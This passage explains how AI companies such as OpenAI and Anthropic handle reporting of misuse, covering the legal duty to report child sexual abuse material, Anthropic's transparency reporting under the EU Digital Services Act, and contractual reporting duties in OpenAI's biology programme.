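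The clearest legal duty to report covers child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says US law requires it and other providers to report apparent cases, and it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero-retention contracts. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching files against a list of known images. That method works because the images are illegal whatever the user intends, whereas a list of bridges is not illegal in itself.

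Neither company describes a similar duty to report a customer who seems to be preparing a target list. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) fulfils a different duty, to publish information about how the company moderates content. For services covered by that law, Anthropic uses both its own detection systems and reports from users.

Contracts can require customers to report misuse where the law does not. Organisations in OpenAI's biology programme must name someone to oversee access, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. A university can see who enters its laboratory and what they do with the results, so it may notice a harmful purpose long before an AI company could. The reporting duty is of little use if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse.
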